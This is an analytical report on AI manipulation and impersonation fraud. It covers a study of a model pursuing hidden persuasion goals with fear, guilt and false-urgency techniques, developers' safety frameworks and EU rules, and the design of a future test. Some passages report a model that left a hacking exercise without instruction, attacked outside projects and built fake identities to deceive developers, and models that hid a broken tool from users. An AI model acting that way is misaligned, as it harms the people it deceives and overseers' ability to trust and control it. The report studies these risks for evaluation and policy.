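Propensity is how often the model used manipulative techniques, whether or not they worked. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight techniques: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, disparaging a group of people, making people doubt their own perception, making them doubt the people and institutions around them, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. These eight do not include claiming a false identity.

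Another language model judged which replies contained a technique, but only in the policy conversations. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with untrained human raters only 57% of the time on a set of harder cases. On a small sample of the harder cases, experts' agreement with the judge was only 0.15, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and their agreement with the untrained raters was even lower. The exact propensity figures are therefore less reliable than large differences between them.

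### How the study put money at stake

After giving their final opinion, participants had two chances to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser, which cost nothing. The other chance involved spending money. In the policy experiments, people could donate some or all of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaign group that shared their final view. In the health experiments, they could give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement.

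Participants in the finance experiments got an extra $1, £1 or ₹60, which they could keep or stake on the investment strategy they had just chosen. The instructions told them that a replay of past market data would double the stake, leave it unchanged or halve it. If those three outcomes were equally likely, a staked dollar would return

(2 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = $1.17

on average. Investing was thus a reasonable bet whatever the model had argued, which may be why 52% of the people who only read the cards did it.

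Akbulut and colleagues invented the campaign groups, the funds and the supplements, and they never ran the market replay. They told participants this afterwards and made them pass a quiz about it. During the policy experiments, they stopped participants from leaving the browser window, so nobody could look up the campaign groups. The stakes felt real to anyone who believed the story, but they were tiny compared with a victim's savings, and the researchers had given participants the money.

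### Results by subject

The percentages below come from the paper's counts. The first two rows for each subject cover different people, because each participant could either change sides or strengthen an existing view.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Model not told to manipulate | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
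| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
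| Health: paid for supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Conversations had their largest effects in finance. People were about three times as likely to strengthen a view after talking to the manipulative model (49% against 17%, an odds ratio of 4.76). In policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs and got more petition signatures than the cards, but did not significantly increase donations.

The manipulative model got 59% of health participants to strengthen their view, compared with 49% in finance. Yet DeepMind's summary of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), reports that the model was least effective in health. This is true relative to the cards, because the health cards, which imitated reviews from focus groups, worked far better than the finance cards, which imitated analysts' opinions. A weaker set of health cards might have made the model look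 much more dangerous.

The model also seems to have been a worse conversation partner on health, where participants rated it less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive than on the other two subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on medical topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. When the model had not been told to manipulate, significantly fewer people strengthened their view than after reading the cards.

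The manipulative model affected people's beliefs much more than their spending. In policy, the share of people who changed sides was 18 percentage points higher with the model than with the cards, but the share who donated was less than 3 points higher. In finance, the effect on spending was clear but still only about 10 points, compared with 30 or more for beliefs. Some of the increase in spending may reflect greater confidence after a long discussion, since people were staking money on their own strategy rather than directly obeying the model. An experiment that measures only whether people believe an impostor could overestimate how many would pay by a similar margin or a larger one.

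### Did manipulative techniques help?

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative technique when it had instructions to use them, and 8.8% did when it had only the hidden goal. The lower figure isn't negligible. If each reply had an independent 8.8% chance of being manipulative, the share of five-reply conversations with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ = about 37%

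In practice, manipulative replies probably cluster in the same conversations, which would make the share lower.

More than tripling the rate of manipulative replies made little difference to what participants did. The more manipulative version of the model got 49% of the participants who disagreed with it on policy to change sides, compared with 46% for the other version. The 95% confidence interval for this difference is about −3 to +9 percentage points. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulation doesn't reliably predict its success, so evaluators need to measure both.

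They are right to separate the two measures, but the results still suggest that manipulation has a small benefit. Before rounding, the manipulative version did better on all 12 outcomes in the table, and three of those differences were significant: strengthened views in finance, and both belief measures in health. The outcomes aren't independent, since the same people contribute to several of them, but the pattern is consistent. It's unclear whether the benefit comes from the eight techniques, because the other version was also told not to deceive anyone.

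Akbulut and colleagues also found that beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations that included disparaging a group or casting doubt on other sources. No technique was significantly associated with signing or donating.

These are only correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since a model might turn to guilt after someone has already resisted persuasion. We also can't infer that fear is a poor tactic for an impostor, because fear of what a policy might do to the country is very different from fear that a thief is emptying one's bank account.

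### Differences between countries

Results differed between countries on all 12 outcomes. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to sign, pay or ask for advice in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen a view on policy and to donate. Otherwise those two countries were fairly similar, with no significant difference in 7 of 12 comparisons. (The paper's text gives 9 of 14, but its table has only 12.)

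Akbulut and colleagues take this as evidence that results on AI manipulation from one region may not apply in another. That may well be true, but the test can't establish it because it combined all three groups, including the people who only read cards. If Indian participants are more willing to sign petitions in general, they would sign more after reading cards as well as after talking to the model. To show that the model's effect differed, the researchers would have to compare its advantage over the cards in each country. The policy questions and sums of money also differed between countries.

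For the same reason, the study can't show whether an AI impostor would do better in India than in Britain. It does suggest that the share of people who pay in one country is a poor guide to the share who would pay in another.

### What is missing for impersonation

Participants in these experiments knew they were chatting with an AI system, and in the finance and health experiments the researchers had told them they were testing an AI-powered platform. The model hid its goal, but it didn't claim to be a bank, a relative or a government office, and it had no voice, displayed phone number or inside knowledge to make such a claim believable.

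The researchers invented campaign groups and investment funds and presented them as real. Every group of participants saw these false identities, so the experiments can't show how much they contributed to the results. An offender's main advantage may be that people believe this kind of false identity.

Akbulut and colleagues also left out several situations that matter for fraud, including companionship, romance and the targeting of vulnerable people. They tested the model as the manipulator, not as a tool for someone else's scam. King writes that DeepMind plans to study audio, video, images and agents next. The company has also released the materials for running the experiments, so other researchers could add a false identity. DeepMind uses the method to test whether its models reach its capability level for harmful manipulation.

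### What OpenAI has measured before release

OpenAI used to run tests that looked more like fraud. In 2024 and early 2025, its system cards, the safety documents a developer publishes with new models, reported two games between language models. In MakeMePay, a model playing a con artist tried to talk another model into giving it some of its money. In MakeMeSay, one model had to get another to say a codeword without letting it guess what the word was.

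The codeword game measures whether a model can steer a conversation without revealing its purpose. An impostor needs that skill, but the game doesn't involve winning trust or getting someone to give up anything of value. The payment game is closer to a scam, though its results depend on what one counts. GPT-4.5 got paid more often than OpenAI's earlier models largely by asking for a few dollars at a time, so its payments were smaller. With invented numbers, a con artist who gets $3 from 60% of targets makes

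60% × $3 = $1.80 per target

while one who gets $40 from 20% makes $8. The first has three times the success rate and less than a quarter of the takings.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports capability tests for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but not for persuasion or impersonation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does list harmful manipulation among the company's risk areas. The system card treats fraud as a type of request that the model should handle safely. OpenAI reports that Astra handles these requests more safely than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it can take actions as well as write, as measured by the share of cases in which the model's responses and actions stay within OpenAI's policies.

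A good score on this measure shows that the model often refuses to help with obvious fraud, but not how convincing it would be if someone got around those refusals.

OpenAI also tests how well the model resists attempts to get around them. Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of a fixed set of attacks, depending on the category, while GPT-5.6 Sol had refused between 5.8% and 59%. The categories were biology, violence and cybersecurity, so these figures don't show whether the large improvement carries over to fraud.

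Refusals are probably harder to get right for impersonation than for biological weapons, because the individual requests can look ordinary. A bank, for example, legitimately needs polite messages about suspicious payments. OpenAI makes a similar point about hacking, where a user can combine individually permissible steps into something harmful.

The card's deception tests measure something else: whether the model misleads its own user about its work. For example, OpenAI gave models a task that required a search while the search tool was broken, and counted how often they didn't mention the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. A model could be honest with its user and still write lies for that user to send to someone else.

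The closest result to impersonation comes from an outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects that weren't part of the exercise. Its methods included creating fake identities to deceive the projects' developers and making useful contributions first to gain their trust. Nobody had told it to do this. Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited it more explicitly.

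These counts include every kind of out-of-bounds attack, so fake identities appeared in at most 12% of runs, and perhaps far fewer. Inventing a contributor isn't quite impersonation unless the contributor claims to be a particular person or to act for an organisation. Still, the result concerns propensity, which refusal tests miss entirely, and the trust-building resembles the slow grooming that Whitty's interviewees described. It is unknown whether Astra would have fooled real people, because other language models simulated everything it interacted with.

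### Can a model stand in for the victim?

Tests with simulated victims are cheap and fast, and nobody gets hurt. Researchers can also use them to run experiments that ethics rules would forbid with real people. For example, they can run ten thousand conversations overnight in which a simulated pensioner can lose a lifetime's savings. It is unclear whether we can learn anything about real pensioners from the results.

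Akbulut and colleagues provide a rare comparison because, besides the policy conversations with people, they generated conversations in which a language model played the participant. They instructed this model to be either well informed or not, and to tend either to accept the other model's suggestions or to resist them.

| Gemini's instructions | Manipulative replies to people | Manipulative replies to simulated participants |
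|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal, told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Hidden goal, not told to manipulate | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Help the participant decide | – | 1.9% |

The simulation got the levels badly wrong, with more than twice as many manipulative replies as in the real conversations. It did better on the comparison between instructions. Telling the model to manipulate multiplied the rate by

30.3/8.8 = 3.4 with people

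64.5/22.3 = 2.9 with simulated participants

Appealing to fear, appealing to guilt and disparaging a group were the most common techniques in both settings. A developer could therefore have used the simulation to learn which instructions were riskier, but not how often people would encounter manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues think the levels differed because simulated participants behave differently in conversation than real people. The simulated participants were instructed to ask follow-up questions, and in some versions to challenge what they heard, which might have provoked more pressure from the model. But the researchers note that they could prompt the model more aggressively without real people present. If they did so here, part of the gap would come from the prompting.

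More importantly, the comparison covers only what the manipulator did. It doesn't show whether simulated participants changed their minds or gave up money as often as people did, though a test like MakeMePay assumes that they do. They could be easier or harder to manipulate than people. A model trained to be helpful may give money to anyone with a sad story, while one trained on thousands of scam warnings may recognise a pretext that would fool most people. The result can also depend on which model plays the victim. In Roy's simulated arguments, how often minds changed depended more on the listening model than on the arguing one.

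A capable model in the offender's role may also notice that the victim isn't real. OpenAI found something like this when it replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools. The replays were fairly realistic. A judge asked to pick the genuine version chose Astra's replay 43% of the time, and a perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time. Yet Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which a mixture of models had done. A model that suspects a test might hold back, or might lie more freely because it thinks nobody will suffer.

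Simulated victims could give the wrong success rates and still be useful, provided they ranked models and pretexts in the same order as people do. Checking this would require running the same impostors against simulated victims and people. Until someone does, a low score against simulated victims is weak evidence that a model is safe, though a high score is a reason to test it on people.

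## Limits on persuasion and manipulation in company frameworks and EU rules

Several AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Most use capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which the developer requires extra safeguards. OpenAI set thresholds for persuasion in 2023 and dropped them in 2025. Google has a manipulation threshold that it calls exploratory. Developers who follow the European Union's code of practice must assess manipulation but can choose their own threshold. None of these approaches is well suited to impersonation fraud.

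### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks, OpenAI (2023) defined four levels of persuasion by comparing a model with what people can already do. It reasoned that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort and that a model could make it almost free.

| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI worried about | Could OpenAI release it? |
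|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are common | Yes |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Biased journalism, vote campaigns, "typical scams or spear phishers" | Yes |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Elections | No |
| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act against their own interest | Control of states, theft of secrets | No, and development must stop |

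The last column applies to the model with its safeguards in place, so OpenAI could still have released a highly persuasive model if its safeguards brought the risk down to Medium.

The 2023 framework places ordinary scams at Medium, so it allowed OpenAI to release a model that made them much cheaper. OpenAI compared the effect to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. Heiding and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about scam calls, seeing cheap automation as the main danger. The best models of 2024 had probably already reached Medium, since Hackenburg and colleagues found the models' political messages about as persuasive as human ones.

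The two higher levels would be poor indicators of fraud risk. An offender whose calls cost almost nothing doesn't need the ability to convince almost anyone, because convincing 1% of targets may be enough. The High level is also hard to test, since no experimenter can recruit a national leader as the human baseline.

OpenAI's persuasion category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), so a test of impersonation would have belonged there.

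### The removal in April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A risk must now meet five criteria to be tracked. OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet them, without going through them one by one. The table applies the criteria to impersonation fraud.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does impersonation fraud meet it? |
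|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from advanced AI to severe harm | Yes for fraud, doubtful for harm on the scale required |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly, since experiments measure compliance but not losses |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Probably not |
| Net new | Impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Unclear: the fraud is old, but the low cost may be new |
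| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can feasibly put right | Often, though banks recover some of the money |

The third criterion is the hardest to meet. If "hundreds of billions" starts at $200 billion, it is

$200 billion / $3.5 billion = about 57

times what Americans reported losing to impostors in 2025. Even the FTC's highest estimate for fraud of every kind in 2024, $195.9 billion, falls just short.

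OpenAI also argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. Its announcement of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists what would replace the thresholds: the Model Spec (its document on how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company also backed state bills on labelling AI-generated content.

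Most of these measures are about politics. The misuse investigations could catch a fraudster, but the campaigning rules wouldn't. Labels might help someone check a recording, but they are unlikely to help a person on the phone with a cloned voice.

OpenAI's framework still mentions social engineering under "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. There, deceiving people is a step towards some other severe harm, such as a cyberattack, so a model that only defrauded pensioners of their savings wouldn't obviously qualify.

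### The dispute over the removal

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the change from both sides. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, argued that persuasion may be extremely dangerous to particular people, such as children or those who know little about AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies would drop risks from their frameworks just as their models came close to posing them.

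An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked to remain anonymous, thought the change was reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than weapons or cyberattacks, so a company could address malicious uses through its terms of service.

He was right that persuasion is hard to measure, since the experiments on political persuasion needed tens of thousands of people. But OpenAI's second version has a separate list of "Research Categories" for abilities that need more study before they can be measured rigorously, so the difficulty is a better reason to move persuasion to that list than to remove it. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's own o3 model recommended at least this move when he asked it to assess the company's argument.

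Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argues that OpenAI should still watch for the old Critical level. If a model could get almost anyone to act against their own interest, the people responsible for society's response would be as easy to manipulate as everyone else.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether such a model is possible. The small gains from scale in the political experiments don't suggest that one is close, but a company can keep checking for an unlikely event with little effort. The removal mattered less for ordinary fraud than it seems, because the old framework permitted the release of models that helped with typical scams. The removal did end OpenAI's commitment to keep measuring persuasion.

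Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised another change. He said the new version no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. The 2023 version had promised to test models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. The change matters for persuasion because fine-tuning can make a model more persuasive without making it larger.

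### Harmful manipulation returns in 2026

A year later, OpenAI included a related risk in a different document, its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) introduced this framework on 28 May to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, including a Californian law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of OpenAI's approach.

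In the new document, OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy, and it doesn't mention fraud.

OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and three for loss of control. For manipulation, it refers to "this risk tier" but doesn't describe what a model would have to do to reach it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and warns that the tier may change substantially. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but is still working out how to assess manipulation.

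OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than tests before release. There is a good argument for this, since monitoring can show that one account has sent 10,000 polite messages about a suspicious payment, each of which looks innocent on its own. But monitoring starts only once the model can already do harm, and a developer can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer, as the models in the phishing trial at a German university did. Tests before release could also help a developer decide how closely to monitor a model, so the two complement each other.

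OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes a model acting on its own in ways that would be theft or extortion if a person did them. A model that posed as a bank to take someone's savings might therefore count as a loss of control if it decided to do so by itself, but not if it was following a fraudster's instructions.

The Preparedness Framework may soon change. By August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and another model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework in response, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's announcement covers monitoring, alignment and security, but not persuasion.

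On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework, and no replacement seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec, one of the places it moved persuasion to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

### Google's exploratory level

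Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) describes a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially" change their beliefs and behavior in particular high-stakes situations, resulting in additional expected harm "at severe scale".

This wording covers behaviour as well as beliefs, which is important because the model in Google DeepMind's experiments changed people's beliefs much more than their spending. It could apply to an AI caller that talks a victim into a payment, but probably not to a model that drafts an email for a human fraudster to send, because the victim never interacts with that model.

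"Expected harm" is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a million small thefts could add up to a severe total. But Google gives no figure for "severe", so it is hard to say how much fraud would qualify.

A footnote explains that "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Suppose that impostors would steal $10 billion a year in that world, $14 billion with the models already available, and $15 billion after Google released a new one (invented figures). Then

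compared with no generative AI: $15 billion − $10 billion = $5 billion

compared with existing models: $15 billion − $14 billion = $1 billion

Google uses the first kind of comparison to define the threshold, but it can consider the second when it decides whether to release the model. If other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the extra risk from its own model probably low. This reasoning makes sense for one company judging one release, but if every developer follows it, total losses can keep growing while each release looks almost harmless.

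Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations to find models that are getting close to the threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, Google must develop safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must then accept the remaining risk before any general release.

Google also recommends "Security Level 2+" to protect the model from theft. This level builds on the second level of a scale developed by RAND, an American research organisation, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Version 3.1 introduced it for manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google decided against stricter security for manipulation because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself, so the added protection wouldn't justify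 hindering innovation.

The point about speed seems fair for fraud, since thefts spread over months give banks and the police time to react. The point about society's defences is less certain. Older people who knew more about scams were better at resisting a fake agency, but many victims of romance fraud ignored friends who warned them. Stricter security would do little to prevent either problem if a small, freely available model is good enough.

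Version 3.1 also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for the risk that a model undermines human control. It has not set one for manipulation, though it may add others.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the chapter. In a statement on the *AI Act Documents* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, they call the code a voluntary tool. Developers must still meet the Act's obligations, but they may do so in another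 way.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who use the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They estimate how likely and severe the harm would be and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the process until it is.

The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" do or believe, through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual. It gives particular weight to conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. It also mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights, but automated scam calls to a million pensioners could fit the definition well, because they use conversation to deceive a large population. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply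 with the code, but the framework's definition leaves out deception and gives only political examples.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's document under the code might look like. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, included sample tiers to show how specific a threshold can be:

- **Cyberattacks:** the model can solve, half of the time, hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours.
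- **Chemical and biological weapons:** the model makes it significantly more likely that non-experts succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people.
- **Harmful manipulation:** METR says that developers should define a measurable tier here, but leaves the tier itself blank.

METR suggests safeguards against manipulation, such as filtering, monitoring conversations and working with the platforms that use the model. It also lists two possible tests, one on the persuasiveness of language models and one on AI-generated propaganda. The code doesn't prescribe tiers, so METR wrote its own, but each risk needs at least one tier that the developer's models haven't yet reached. OpenAI's public text on manipulation doesn't seem to meet that standard, but it is only a summary of the company's framework for the EU, and the full version may contain more.

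METR also cites a proposal to limit the yearly probability of a harm, for example to no more than a 10% chance that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. This wouldn't work for fraud, because the chance that somebody uses a language model in a scam this year is practically 100%. A useful limit would have to cap the amount of harm.

Critics of the code have focused on democracy. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament objected to a draft that made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. After the final version came out, the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD, 2025) welcomed the mention of democratic processes but found the language too abstract to act on. It wanted the code to name concrete threats, such as attempts to stop people from voting. The same criticism applies to fraud, because a developer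 could follow the code's wording and test only political persuasion.

### Millions of small thefts

The frameworks also differ in how they add up harm. OpenAI's two documents use very different definitions.

| Document | Harm that counts as severe | Could many small thefts qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only if the total were enormous |
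| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident | Doubtful |
| Google's framework, version 3.1 | "Severe scale", with no figure | Possibly |

The single-incident condition is a problem for fraud. Suppose that a new model increased reported American losses to impostors by 30%:

0.30 × $3.5 billion = $1.05 billion a year

This is above OpenAI's $1 billion, but no single theft would come anywhere near it. Americans reported an average loss of at most about $3,500 per impostor scam, counting the many reports without any loss. At that rate, $1 billion would take

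$1 billion / $3,500 = about 286,000 thefts

Even the cloned-voice fraud that reportedly cost a private bank $108 million would have to happen ten times to reach the first definition's threshold, and that definition does not count separate thefts together. Under the Preparedness Framework, the thefts could count together, but their $1.05 billion total would still be too small, at only about half of one per cent of $200 billion.

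OpenAI's definition of systemic risk "includes" billion-dollar incidents, so it doesn't strictly exclude everything else. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. If a single gang used one model to rob 286,000 people in a month, a court or regulator might well treat the campaign as a single event. METR's sample scenarios for ransomware, where criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, similarly reach billions by adding up the losses of several victims in one coordinated campaign. But most impersonation fraud comes from many unconnected offenders, and no reading of "a single incident" would combine their thefts.

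### Should banks and phone companies deal with it?

A reasonable reply is that frameworks for catastrophic risk should not cover fraud, and that consumer protection agencies, banks and phone companies should deal with it, as they did before AI. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers less severe harms, and that it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention. Google also has other policies for risks outside its framework.

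These institutions have advantages over AI developers. A bank that delays a suspicious payment protects its customer whether the caller was a person, a leading AI model or a small model on a fraudster's laptop. The bank can also see the payment, which the developer usually can't. Banks and the police recover or refund a good share of the money lost to some kinds of fraud. A developer that treated every serious crime as a catastrophe might also focus less on pandemics.

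The weakness of this reply is that such defences must keep up with the number of attempts. If AI makes calls so cheap that offenders make ten times as many, and everything else stays the same, a bank that now stops half of the fraudulent payments would have to stop 95% just to keep losses level:

1 × 50% = 10 × 5%

Refunds don't solve this, because they only move the loss to the bank.

Banks and phone companies also tend to learn what a new model can do from its first victims, whereas its developer can test it before release. Payment and telephone rules may well be the best way to limit the losses, but banks and phone companies would still need the developer's measurements to know in advance what a model can do.

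## A test across model sizes, and a threshold that could use it

No published experiment can yet show how much a larger model would help an impostor. The political experiments compared models of many sizes but didn't test impersonation, and the impersonation experiments didn't isolate the effect of size. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) set the toughest human baseline so far by matching six AI models against champion debaters and professional fundraisers, but it didn't compare model sizes either.

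| Experiment | Outcome measured | Realism | Human baseline | Cues varied | Model sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, recorded calls | Typed digits | Unannounced calls to staff | Recorded human voice | Number, name, voice, institution, pretext | No language model |
| Harris and colleagues, live callers | Gave information | Calls to volunteers | Human callers only | Pretext, request | No language model |
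| Barrington and colleagues, voice clones | Judged the voice | Short clips | Real recordings | Voice | One voice system |
| *You Creep! It Really Worked!* | Reaction to a call | Real calls to 7 people | None | None | No comparison |
| Heiding and colleagues, scam recordings | Said they would comply | One recording or transcript | Human voices | Story, voice | Six systems, size not isolated |
| Figueiredo and colleagues, AI calls | Gave an invented secret | Live calls, role-play | None | Request | One model |
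| Heiding and colleagues, emails | Clicked | Emails to volunteers | Expert writers | Personal details | No comparison |
| Czybik and colleagues, emails | Clicked | Emails to staff | Expert writer | Personal details | 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Francia and colleagues, emails | Ratings, stated response | Emails they knew were fake | None | Personal details | One model |
| Gressel and colleagues, chats | Installed an app | A week of live chat | Trained university staff | None | One agent |
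| Hackenburg and colleagues, messages | Opinion | One message | Human messages | None | 70 million to about 300 billion |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations | Opinion | Live chat | None | Personal details | 19 models, up to 405 billion with the same post-training |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, experts | Opinion, donations | Live chat | Debaters, fundraisers | None | Six models, size not isolated |
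| Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation | Opinion, small payments | Live chat with a known AI | None | None | One model |

The missing test would have models of different sizes, all with the same post-training, impersonate people in live interactions, and would include skilled human impostors for comparison. It would vary the cues independently and have the impostors ask their targets to give something up.

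### What skilled people achieve against AI

The experiment with experts shows how much work a fair human baseline takes. British participants chatted by text with an AI model or a person, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement with a policy before and after. The experts were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

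The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, perhaps by chance, but still moved opinions 4.1 points less than the AI did.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to +1.6) when the researchers made it write replies about as short and slow as the debaters'. Normally, the AI sent 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

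An AI can send 294 words of text in a second, but saying them on the phone would take about two minutes at an ordinary 150 words a minute, and most people would interrupt. The AI's advantage in text therefore probably shrinks on the phone, though nobody has tested this with skilled callers.

In a second contest, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers, so much of the gap came from donors giving more. A test that counts only how many people comply could miss such an effect.

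### One family of models, several cues

A test of impersonation could compare models from one family, say five sizes from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, with the same training text and post-training. Each model would play the same impostors in live phone calls. All the models would use the same speech system, so that only their choice of words differed.

Even then, a small model might fail only because it responds less well to instructions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was worse than larger ones at making its language more or less persuasive when told to. An offender could partly overcome this with better instructions, so researchers should put equal effort into finding good instructions for each size, instead of writing one set that suits the largest model. They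 should also give every model the same reply delay in the main test, because larger models tend to be slower and an awkward pause can expose a caller.

The test would independently randomize three cues: whether the caller claims to be from the target's employer or an outside company, whether the phone shows a familiar number, and whether the voice belongs to a colleague or a stranger. Using one pretext that suits both institutions, such as a failed payment, would keep the pretext from changing with the institution, as it did in Arizona.

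The simulated loss has to matter to participants, because people give away invented secrets far more readily than real ones. Researchers could give each participant $20 in an account with a private code and have the impostor ask for the code. Anyone who gave it away would lose the money until the researchers returned it at the end of the call.

Some participants should also get a genuine call from the study's payment office. Otherwise, a group that refuses every caller would look very good at spotting impostors.

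For the human baseline, researchers could hire professional security testers, who phone a company's staff with the company's permission to see who can be fooled. The testers would need the same facts as the models, time to practise and a bonus for each success. They could also use the same voices as the models, with software that applies a cloned voice to a person's speech.

### How many people the test needs

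Suppose that 10% of people comply with a smaller model and 12% with a larger one. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) at the 0.05 significance threshold, the number of people needed per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.02² = about 3,800

where p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

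| Smaller model | Larger model | People per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |
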